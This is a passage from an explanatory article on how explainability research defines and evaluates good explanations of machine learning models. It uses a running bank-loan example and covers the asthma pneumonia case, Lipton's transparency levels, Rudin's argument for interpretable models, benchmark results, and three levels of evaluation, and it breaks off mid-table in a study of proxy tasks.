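# How explainability research defines and evaluates a good explanation

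## What counts as an explanation of a machine learning model

Explainability research, also called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) or interpretable machine learning, develops methods that tell people why a machine learning model gave a particular output, or how the model works in general. Developers choose a model's general form rather than writing its rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs fit a set of past examples. The resulting model can predict well even when no one, including its developers, can put into ordinary words what it does with the data. Researchers have proposed many methods for explaining such models, but how to tell a good explanation from a bad one is much less settled. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) counted 312 papers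 that introduced an explanation method at twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020.

### The setting and the definitions

Suppose a bank automates its lending with a model, f, trained on the records of past borrowers. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. These details form the input, x. The output, f(x), is a score, and the bank refuses her a loan because her score is below its threshold, t. An explanation method, e, is a procedure for producing something a person can read about the model. In the notation of Nauta and colleagues, e(f(x)) is an explanation of one output and e(f) is an explanation of the model as a whole. The applicant wants an explanation of her score, while a regulator checking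 the bank's lending policy probably wants an explanation of the whole model.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They took the core of this definition from a dictionary and conceded that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive. Nauta and colleagues borrowed the phrasing to define an explanation as a presentation, in terms a person can understand, of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour. "Reasoning" means how the model reached a particular output, such as how it got from an applicant's details to a refusal. "Functioning" means the model's internal workings and data structures, and "behaviour" means the pattern of its outputs, which an outsider could chart without looking inside the model.

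That definition is deliberately broad. A one-line letter to the applicant and a long technical description of a neural network both satisfy it, though neither could replace the other. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) addresses this by defining an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and for some purpose. A model is then explainable if it has a representation that is accurate, understandable to its audience and suited to its purpose. Neither definition of an explanation requires accuracy, so an explanation can be wrong about the model, and its quality has to be tested separately.

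Most authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Nauta and colleagues equate the two, and note that those who separate them disagree about where the difference lies. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and academic researchers, who did not agree on how to define the terms or tell them apart. Fifteen people are too few to represent the field, but the literature gives the same impression. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas.

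A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, but it need not describe how the decision was made. For example, "People with small balances often default" might justify refusing an applicant credit even if the model ignored the applicant's balance.

### Why anyone needs an explanation

Many models need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. They say a system can go unexplained if unacceptable outputs have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use thoroughly enough to trust it, even if it is imperfect.

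They argue that explanations are needed when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. Training requires a quantity to optimise, such as how accurately f predicts default. The bank also wants its lending to be lawful and fair, and to withstand a recession, but no one has expressed all of these requirements as a number. Training therefore can't optimise for them, and a good test score can't show that the model meets them, because the score doesn't measure them either. A person who can see some of the model's reasoning might notice when it fails to meet them.

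Doshi-Velez and Kim give five kinds of incompleteness. Scientists want knowledge, which nobody can define well enough to optimise. Safety engineers cannot list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. In their ethics example, a lender approving loans can build in protection for the groups it has thought of but overlook a bias it never considered. Sometimes the objective is a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. And two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, can conflict, and someone has to settle the trade-off case by case.

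Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be very uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and use it in their calculations. Similarly, a bank with few past borrowers can use statistics to calculate the wide margin of error in its predictions. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a consideration that was never written down, and collecting more data to narrow the margin of error doesn't add the missing consideration.

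Lipton reached much the same view a year earlier, tracing the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what training optimises and the real-world consequences of errors. He also questioned the popular claim that trust requires explanations. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and an explanation adds nothing.

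The incompleteness argument establishes that there is a gap, but not that explanations fill it. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to make the effects of such gaps visible. They also observe that where researchers formalised a missing criterion, as with some notions of fairness and privacy, rigorous work went ahead without interpretability.

### The asthma rule

The standard illustration comes from American hospitals. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount a project of the mid-1990s that set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model. (AUC is the probability that a model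 ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than one who survived; guessing gives 0.5.)

Another system in the same study learned explicit if-then rules, including one that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. This pattern was in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have endangered some of the most vulnerable patients. Testing on held-out data would not have revealed the problem, because that data contained the same pattern.

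The project team rejected the neural networks and used logistic regression. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, but they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They worried about what else the networks might have learned that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia.

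Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients in one of that study's datasets, keeping the rest for testing. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each feature and a few for pairs of features, so a doctor can examine each curve on its own. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not recognised. The researchers suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. An expert could correct the asthma curve by setting it to zero or redrawing it.

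*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) argues that changing one weight by hand does not fix the model. The model estimated the risk of death for patients who receive the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know who could safely go without that care. This criticism seems right, and it fits the incompleteness argument fairly well, because the explanation exposed a flaw in how people had posed the problem but did not supply the correct risk for an untreated asthmatic.

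### The forms an explanation takes

Explanations of the same loan refusal can look quite different. The table lists the main forms, with an example of each. The counterfactual is the one Günther and colleagues use, and the other examples are invented.

| Form | What it consists of | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A number for each part of the input, giving how much it mattered | Balance −0.30, income −0.08, age +0.02 |
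| Rationale | A selected part of the input, without weights | The account balance |
| Counterfactual | A changed input that leads to a different output | With a balance of $14,000, the loan goes through |
| Simpler stand-in model | A small model that imitates f | A decision tree with three questions that usually agrees with f |
| Similar examples | Past or typical cases close to this one | Five earlier applicants like her, four of them refused |
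| Written text | Sentences in ordinary language | "Your savings are low for a loan of this size" |
| Account of internal parts | A description of what components inside the model do | A group of units in the network that reacts to low balances and pushes the score down |

In the literature that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, feature attribution was the most common form of explanation, and most methods explained single outputs. The reviewers did not count counterfactuals as a form because a counterfactual answers a different question and can take any of the forms.

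*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter et al., 2017) proposes explaining a decision with a counterfactual, which describes the "closest possible world", the one where the smallest change produces the desired result. For example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 a year learns that £45,000 would have secured it. One refusal can have several counterfactuals, since there may be several routes to approval, and Wachter and colleagues thought that a range of them might often help more than the nearest one alone.

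A counterfactual can be correct and still mislead. Suppose the bank advises the 32-year-old to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save it, and reapply at 34. Günther and colleagues point out that she is assuming a balance above $14,000 would do as well as $14,000 exactly, and that the advice will still apply when she is two years older and earning more. The explanation guarantees neither. It establishes only that f reaches the threshold t at one point, the applicant exactly as she is now with $10,000 more in the account. If the boundary between approval and refusal is smooth, her plan will probably work. But some common kinds of model have jagged boundaries, where a further increase in income or savings can change an approval back to a refusal, and she has no way of knowing which kind the bank uses.

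They propose attaching the missing information. According to their sample card for a small model trained on German credit data, the applicant should open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. On the card, they add that this advice holds for any larger sum as long as she does not open a checking account, but that a change in her job or number of dependants could alter the result.

### How people explain things to one another

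The applicant has trouble with the bank's statement partly because she reads it as she would an explanation from a person. Miller (2017) argued in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers had been relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good and ignoring a large literature on the subject in philosophy and psychology. He surveyed more than 250 publications from that literature.

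Miller's first finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the other unspoken. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative that did not happen the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door shut, but useless when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain both. Likewise, "Why was I refused the loan rather than accepted?" and "Why was I refused when my colleague on the same salary was accepted?" are different questions, and an answer to one may be irrelevant to the other. A method that receives only x and f(x) has to assume a foil. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber dispute that a foil is always present. They hold that some questions simply ask how a fact came about, typically out of curiosity.

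People also expect an explanation to cite only a selection of causes. A story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, often used in psychology experiments, contains over 20 events and 30 causes, but people pick out only one or two. They favour abnormal causes. For example, people say the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986 "because of faulty seals". They don't cite the oxygen in the atmosphere, which the explosion also needed, because oxygen is present at every launch. Miller therefore denies that laying out a model's full chain of causes explains it, since a layperson would still have to find the explanation in that chain.

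He also reports that people find causes more satisfying than statistical generalisations. For example, a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam learns little from hearing that most of the class got 50%. Finally, he finds that explanation is social, so a good explainer fits the answer to what the listener already believes.

Most of this evidence concerns how people explain everyday events and each other's conduct. Applying it to software is Miller's proposal, though a reasonable one. The evidence also describes which explanations people accept, and these may not be true. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, participants explaining a patient's symptoms preferred a single disease to a combination of several, and many still did when the base rates they were given made the combination more likely. Miller remarks that if the aim is to win a user's trust, a less likely but more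 convincing explanation may work better than the true cause. An applicant who wants to know why the bank turned her down could reasonably object to being given such an explanation.

### The correct explanation is normally unknown

The bank can check how well its model f predicts by waiting to see which borrowers repay and counting the errors. It has no similar record against which to check an explanation. Even if the bank has every number inside f and can rerun the calculation, it still lacks an account of the model that a person can follow. If anyone already had a correct account, the bank would not need an explanation method.

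Parts of an explanation can be checked. For example, the bank can feed the altered application into f and confirm that a balance of $14,000 leads to approval. The claim that her balance contributed −0.30 to the score has no equally direct test, because the figure depends on what the method counts as a contribution.

People cannot reliably tell whether an explanation is accurate by judging whether it looks sensible. The asthma rule looked absurd, but it accurately described what the system had learned. Nauta and colleagues, following earlier work, note that when an explanation looks unreasonable, the fault may lie in the model or in the explanation method, and inspection cannot establish which. An inaccurate explanation that looks sensible is worse, because nothing prompts anyone to look further. If f had refused the applicant because of her age, most readers would still find "your balance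 is too low" sensible. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it represents the model accurately and plausible when it convinces people, and readers can judge only plausibility from the explanation itself. When new European Union regulations seemed to promise people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, Lipton asked how anyone could prove such an explanation "correct and not merely appeasing".

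## Transparent models, post-hoc explanations, and local or global scope

If the bank's model were simple enough, the bank could show it to the applicant instead of describing it to her. Lipton calls such a model transparent, and he says transparency answers the question "how does the model work?" Post-hoc explanations answer another question, "what else can the model tell me?" To produce one, someone runs a separate procedure on a trained model. A decision tree with three questions is transparent if the bank uses it to decide loans, but it is a post-hoc explanation if the bank decides with a large neural network and offers the tree as a summary.

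Post-hoc explanations let the bank keep whichever model predicts best. Lipton points out that people's explanations of their own conduct are probably post-hoc too, since the way someone makes a decision may differ from the way they later explain it. Such explanations can be useful, but they can also hide the real reasons for a decision. In hiring and university admissions, he notes, talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Developers who adjust an explanation method until its readers are satisfied could similarly end up with explanations that hide how the model decides.

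Lipton adds that his division is not absolute. Researchers use some post-hoc techniques to find out what a model's parameters do, and therefore how the model works. For example, an engineer might probe the bank's network after training and find a group of units that reacts to low balances. Her explanation would be post-hoc because she produced it after training, but it would still describe the network's mechanism.

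### Three levels of transparency

According to Lipton, people who call a model transparent may mean any of three things. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but the limits of human patience and memory restrict how far people can disagree about it.

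Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter, and calculation in a model have an intuitive meaning. For example, one branch of a medical decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs fails this requirement, even if its arithmetic is simple.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its features, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. In 2016, Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep neural networks. He also remarked that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

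Suppose the bank scores applicants with a linear model that has 5,000 features. A clerk who took five seconds for each multiplication would need about seven hours to work out one score. This model is hardly simulatable, even though each weight may have a plain meaning and the training procedure is as well understood as for a model with three features.

The clerk can follow one applicant through a decision tree 20 questions deep by answering at most 20 questions, but the whole tree can have more than a million endpoints. Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two versions, one that depends on the size of the model and one that depends on the work needed to reach a single output. The applicant could check her own refusal by following one path, but the tree would be too large for a regulator who wanted to read the bank's whole lending policy.

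A neural network with three inputs and two internal units has only 11 parameters, so a person could calculate its output in a few minutes. It is therefore more simulatable than the linear model with 5,000 features, though its two units may not correspond to anything a banker would recognise.

Even a small linear model can be hard to interpret. Lipton's example is a model of flu risk in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. In an invented population of 1,000 old and 1,000 young people, suppose 800 of the old and 200 of the young are vaccinated. Among the old, 10% of the vaccinated and 15% of the unvaccinated catch flu, and among the young, 2% and 3% do. Vaccination goes with lower risk in both groups, but 8.4% of all vaccinated people catch flu against 5.4% of the unvaccinated, because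 most of the vaccinated are old. A model without age as a feature will therefore give vaccination a positive weight, and adding age will make the weight negative.

Lipton concludes that no class of model is inherently interpretable, including linear models, rule lists and decision trees. Anyone who calls a model interpretable has to specify the model and the sense of the word. The senses can also conflict. Linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the performance of deep networks, so a developer who chooses a linear model may gain algorithmic transparency but lose decomposability.

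### An accurate account of a model can be wrong about the world

Both flu weights correctly describe their models, but it would be a mistake to read either as the effect of vaccination. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, separate errors in the model from errors in its interpretation. Predictive accuracy is how well the model approximates the relationships in the data, and descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. They add a third requirement, relevancy, which an interpretation meets if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about. A patient, a doctor and a statistician may each want a different explanation of the same genomic model, and all three explanations can be correct.

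Murdoch and colleagues give the lawsuit over race in admissions to Harvard University as a cautionary example. An initial analysis by the university's own research office used logistic regression and found a weight of −0.418 on being Asian and not from a low-income family, with a p-value below 0.001. An expert for the plaintiffs built on this analysis, while an expert for Harvard found that the effect was no longer significant after accounting for certain other variables. Murdoch and colleagues consider both analyses flawed because such weights establish association at best, not causation. Everyone in the dispute could read the models, but transparency could not settle their disagreement about which variables to include.

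Murdoch and colleagues also ask for stability, meaning that people should not interpret any part of a model that changes substantially after small, reasonable changes to the data or the model.

### Local and global explanations

Researchers call an explanation of one output local and an explanation of the whole model global. Suppose the bank's model consists of two rules. For applicants who earn less than $60,000, the score is 20 points plus 3 for every $1,000 in the account. For everyone else, it is 80 points minus 10 for every missed payment, regardless of the balance. The threshold is 62.

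The applicant earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, so she scores 32. Another $1,000 in the account would add 3 points, and another $1,000 of income would add none. A local explanation that attributes her refusal to her balance and gives her income no weight is therefore true. The same statement is false as a global explanation, because someone with an income of $90,000, an empty account and no missed payments scores 80 and gets the loan. It could mislead even the applicant, because if she has never missed a payment, a raise of $10,000 would get her the loan without any further saving.

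A true global explanation can mislead people about individual cases. If nine applicants in ten earn less than $60,000, the bank can fairly say that balance is the most important feature overall, but this is useless to a high earner whom it turned down over two missed payments. Murdoch and colleagues observe that when features interact, a feature's importance varies between inputs. Analysts can combine many local explanations into a global one, but averaging them over the bank's applicants would hide the fact that it uses two rules.

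Lipton contrasts saliency maps with linear models, whose weights are the same for every input. A saliency map marks the parts of an image where a change would most affect a network's output. The map holds only for that image, and moving a single pixel may produce a very different one.

### What access an explanation method needs

The saliency maps that Lipton describes also need access to the network's internals. Software works backwards through the network's calculations to find the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. Other methods need only the outputs. Lipton cites a method by Ribeiro and colleagues that can explain the decisions of any model. It collects the model's outputs for many variations on one input and fits a small linear model to them, which serves as a local explanation.

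A journalist or regulator who can submit test applications but cannot inspect the bank's software has to rely on methods that need only outputs. These methods cannot distinguish two models that give the same output for every possible input, even if the models calculate their outputs in quite different ways. They can therefore support claims about a model's behaviour but not about its internal calculations.

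Access to a model's internals doesn't automatically remove the limit. The gradient depends only on how the output varies with the input, so it would also be the same for both models. Making a claim about the calculation requires examining the intermediate steps.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is a strong advocate of transparent models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, developers should build models that are interpretable from the start. She defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or a trade secret. She usually uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the black box.

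She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original completely, it would be the original, and nobody would need the black box. If the stand-in has a fidelity of 90%, meaning that it gives the same output as the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%. A user who cannot tell which cases those are has little reason to trust it in any of them.

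High fidelity would not be enough either, because a stand-in can reach the same outputs from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data, and that a stand-in that used race could still imitate it well. The explanation "You will be arrested because you are black" would then predict the tool's output without describing how the tool arrived at it.

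Some explanations leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows saliency maps that purport to explain why a network might label a photograph "Siberian husky" and why it might label the same photograph "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. They show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

Rudin also has practical objections. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider it themselves, and she suspects many don't know this. With a transparent model, they could see the omission. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

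Her alternative for the same task is a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from data on Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its rates of correct and mistaken predictions are similar to those of COMPAS. The list may not be fair, but a defendant can see that it uses sex and age and can object.

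The comparison is strong evidence against COMPAS but weaker support for the general argument. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that, according to its documentation, it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Her example is therefore mainly evidence against secrecy. The claim that explanations must be wrong also applies only to explanations that approximate a whole model. The statement "With $14,000 in your account, you would have got the loan" can be exactly true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the bank's model. Rudin rejects such counterfactuals for a different reason: the smallest useful change differs between people and may depend on circumstances not recorded in the database.

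She concedes that transparent models cost more to build. Developers need expertise in the subject to decide what counts as interpretable there, and the optimisation is hard. CORELS looks for the rule list f that minimises

(share of training cases f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f).

With λ set to 0.01, a further rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Searching every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe even for fairly small datasets, but mathematical shortcuts cut the Broward County search to under a minute. Few companies can charge for three rules that anyone can copy, and Rudin sees policy as the only way around this commercial obstacle. She proposes that governments forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to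 report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

### Whether transparency costs accuracy

Rudin's proposals matter most if interpretable models can be as accurate as other models. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She criticises a well-known chart of the trade-off from DARPA, the American defence research agency, because it is not based on data and its axes have no units. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms.

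She limits the claim to structured, tabular data with meaningful features, and accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* (2021) replies that intrinsically explainable models can't handle many interesting real problems. It cites an argument that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Murdoch and colleagues take a middle position, preferring a transparent model whenever its predictive accuracy is reasonable and post-hoc methods when it isn't.

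Lending data is tabular, and recent benchmarks on such data concentrate on additive models, the family to which the pneumonia model with the asthma curve belongs. An additive model computes

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, whose journal version appeared in 2026, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 model runs they found no strict trade-off. They judged interpretability by inspecting the models' graphs themselves.

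Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested their own additive model on 300 tabular datasets in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers (regression) and 7th of 32 at predicting categories (classification). These results are respectable, but ranks do not show how much better the higher-ranked methods performed.

They also tested what happens when new cases differ from the training data. For each dataset, they held out a region that was hard to predict from the rest, trained on the remainder and tested on the held-out region. They compared their model with LightGBM, a popular method that combines many decision trees, using R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model's predictions account for. On the 22 datasets they retained, the additive model's R² fell by 0.247 less than LightGBM's on average. Its R² fell less on 18 of them, but two datasets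 account for more than 60% of the net advantage, and the median advantage is only about 0.12. The result is encouraging for additive models, though it rests on one comparison that the model's developers ran.

The simplest models can be less accurate than other interpretable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and sorted the methods by Lipton's three levels. In regression, the best performers were explainable boosting machines, which are additive models, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Ordinary linear models were near the bottom. In classification, most methods performed about equally well. Some of the more accurate or compact models took much longer to train.

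On this evidence, a bank with tabular data has little reason to assume it needs a black box. It should build a good interpretable model and compare its performance with that of a black box. These benchmarks don't cover images or long texts, where a transparent alternative may not exist.

### Inherent interpretability is also a claim

The benchmarks count a model as interpretable largely because of the family it belongs to, which Lipton warned against. Dimitriadis and colleagues' model includes a surface for every pair of features. With the 46 features of the pneumonia data, such a model would have 46 curves and 1,035 surfaces. Each can be drawn and studied separately, so the model is decomposable, but nobody could hold it all in mind. Some of the curves in Dimitriadis and colleagues' model also bend sharply where there were no data. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey,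 calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are simple enough, and notes that tasks with more than two categories remain difficult even for fairly simple models. Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to a depth of six, because deeper ones can have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

In 2020 Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg replied to Rudin that calling a method inherently interpretable is a claim that people must verify before relying on it. They pointed to attention weights, numbers inside a language model that indicate how much it draws on each word. Researchers had treated these as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on whether the weights account for the output.

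The reply is weaker against the three-rule list, because the rules are the entire calculation and so cannot misrepresent it. Researchers would only need to verify whether judges and defendants can follow them. The reply is much stronger against a large network with one readable component, since the rest of the network may determine most of its output.

### The claim determines the test

If a stand-in decision tree agrees with the bank's model on 99% of applications, that is good evidence that the tree predicts what the model will do, but weak evidence that the model reasons like the tree. An evaluator therefore has to establish what the person offering an explanation is claiming before testing it.

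| What the bank offers | What it claims | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | People can follow how it gets from an application to a score | The intended readers cannot work out its scores, or the part they can read does not determine them |
| A simpler stand-in model | It gives the same outputs as f for a stated range of applicants | Applicants in that range on whom the two disagree |
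| A local feature attribution | Each feature mattered this much to this score, under a stated definition of "mattered" | Changes to the application that affect the score differently from what the definition implies |
| A counterfactual | This altered application would succeed | f refuses the altered application |
| An account of internal parts | This component does this job in the calculation | Disabling the component leaves the job undisturbed, with no other part taking over |

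An explanation can pass the relevant test and still be useless to the applicant. If the bank claims that the explanation will help her predict the model's decisions or make better decisions herself, the evidence has to come from people who try to use it for those tasks.

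## Three levels of evaluation: real tasks, simplified tasks and no human subjects

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that researchers usually judged interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared that a family of models, such as rule lists, was interpretable and looked for the best model within it. Both relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and how realistic the task is, and asked researchers to choose the level that fits their claim.

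To compare the levels, suppose the bank wants to evaluate the feature attribution method that assigned −0.30 to the refused applicant's balance and −0.08 to her income.

### Application-grounded evaluation

In real-task evaluation, researchers measure how well the intended users do their actual task. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with and without explanations. A good explanation might help people find more errors, discover new facts or discriminate less. If experts have little time, researchers can give them a shorter or partial version of the task, which also makes recruitment easier.

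Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with how well human-written explanations help other people do the same task. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether a small gain means the method failed or came close to the most any explanation could achieve.

The bank could ask its loan officers to review 600 old applications that scored near the threshold t. All would come from people who received loans, so the bank would know who repaid. The officers would see some applications with the score alone, some with the score and the attribution, and some with the score and a note from an experienced colleague. The bank would compare the three conditions by the money lost to defaults, the number of good customers refused and the time per application.

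To measure what an explanation adds, an experiment must also test people with the model's prediction alone. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) criticises an experiment in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with a model and its explanations than with their own knowledge alone, but nobody tested them with only the model's prediction, so the improvement may have come entirely from the prediction. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to define the behavioural value of an explanation as people's average accuracy with it minus their average accuracy without it.

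Application-grounded experiments take experts' time and are hard to design well, but they give strong evidence about the task the system is for.

### Human-grounded evaluation

Human-grounded experiments use a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Laypeople can take part, so researchers can recruit more participants for less money. For a 2026 experiment, Baer, Zhang and colleagues, in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, paid 200 people £3 each. This level suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have very little time. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three designs, which the bank could use with volunteers recruited online:

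- **Forced choice.** Participants see two explanations and pick the better one. The bank could show two attributions for the same refusal.
- **Forward simulation.** Participants see an input and an explanation, and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. The bank could show an application with its attribution and ask whether f approves it.
- **Counterfactual simulation.** Participants see an input, its output and an explanation, and say what would have to change to get a different output. The bank could ask how much the refused applicant needs in her account, and check each answer by running it through f.

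The choice of task affects the results. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of recommendations for groups, used forward-simulation, counterfactual and error-detection tasks. Participants who saw no explanations took about 52 seconds per simulation question, 113 per counterfactual question and 37 per error-detection question. Accuracy was highest for error detection, but its questions had only two possible answers, while the others had at least four. The counterfactual questions were harder, perhaps because participants had to simulate the model several times in a row.

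### Functionally grounded evaluation and its condition

At this level no people take part, and researchers use a formal measure as a proxy for explanation quality. The bank could count the features in each attribution, or change the method's highest-ranked feature and record how much f's score changes. It could do this for every application on file without recruiting anyone or seeking ethical approval. Once researchers have a measure, they can treat improving an explanation as an optimisation problem, though often a difficult one.

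Doshi-Velez and Kim consider evaluation without human subjects most appropriate once researchers have validated the class of models or the measure, for example in human-grounded experiments. A new method that produces explanations with fewer features counts as an improvement only if someone has already shown that people benefit from fewer features. They allow exceptions when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

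Later summaries of the taxonomy often omit this condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues, for instance, define functionally grounded evaluation as using algorithms to assess an explanation's intrinsic qualities. Without the condition, researchers can choose any convenient formula, optimise it and report the result as progress.

### How the levels were supposed to connect

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted each level to inform the others. They posed three open questions: which formal proxies are best for which real applications, what a simplified task must retain to preserve the essence of the real one, and what researchers should consider when choosing a proxy for the quality of an explanation.

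They proposed to answer these questions with data. Imagine a matrix M in which each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each entry is how well people did that task with that method. One entry might record how much a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Researchers could then factorise the matrix, which means finding a short list of numbers uᵢ for each task and vⱼ for each method such that

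Mᵢⱼ ≈ uᵢ · vⱼ.

Recommendation systems use the same technique to predict how someone will rate a film they have not seen. Here it could predict which methods are promising for a new task, and researchers might learn from the numbers what makes tasks alike. Filling in the matrix would be expensive because every entry needs an experiment in a real application, so twenty tasks and ten methods would require 200 experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim called for shared repositories of problems, linked to paid experts. One repository they suggested would contain loan discrimination cases in which a model's outputs must help a lawyer.

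They also guessed at what the factorisation would find. Tasks might have similar explanation needs if they resemble each other in:

- **Scope.** Some tasks need a local explanation and others a global one.
- **The area and severity of incompleteness.** One person may be generally curious about how self-driving cars make decisions, while another has a specific list of dangerous situations to check.
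- **Time.** A doctor at the bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, but a scientist may have days.
- **Expertise.** Experts group facts into larger units, so they may cope with, and even prefer, a larger model.

By these criteria, preventing medical errors at the bedside resembles identifying abusive posts on social media, because both involve quick decisions about single cases. Explanation methods might differ in the kind and number of units they use, how they organise and combine those units, and how they express uncertainty. Doshi-Velez and Kim offered these ideas as hypotheses that others could test cheaply in human-grounded experiments. Such experiments are useful only if their results apply to real tasks.

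### Predicting the model and making the decision

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this by using the same materials for a simplified task and a real decision. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained half of its judgements with four photographs of similar meals and the other half with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

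In the simplified task, participants knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, they saw the AI's recommendation and judged the fat content themselves. The researchers analysed data from 183 people in the simplified task and 102 in the decision task, 65 of whom saw explanations.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
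| Simplified task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
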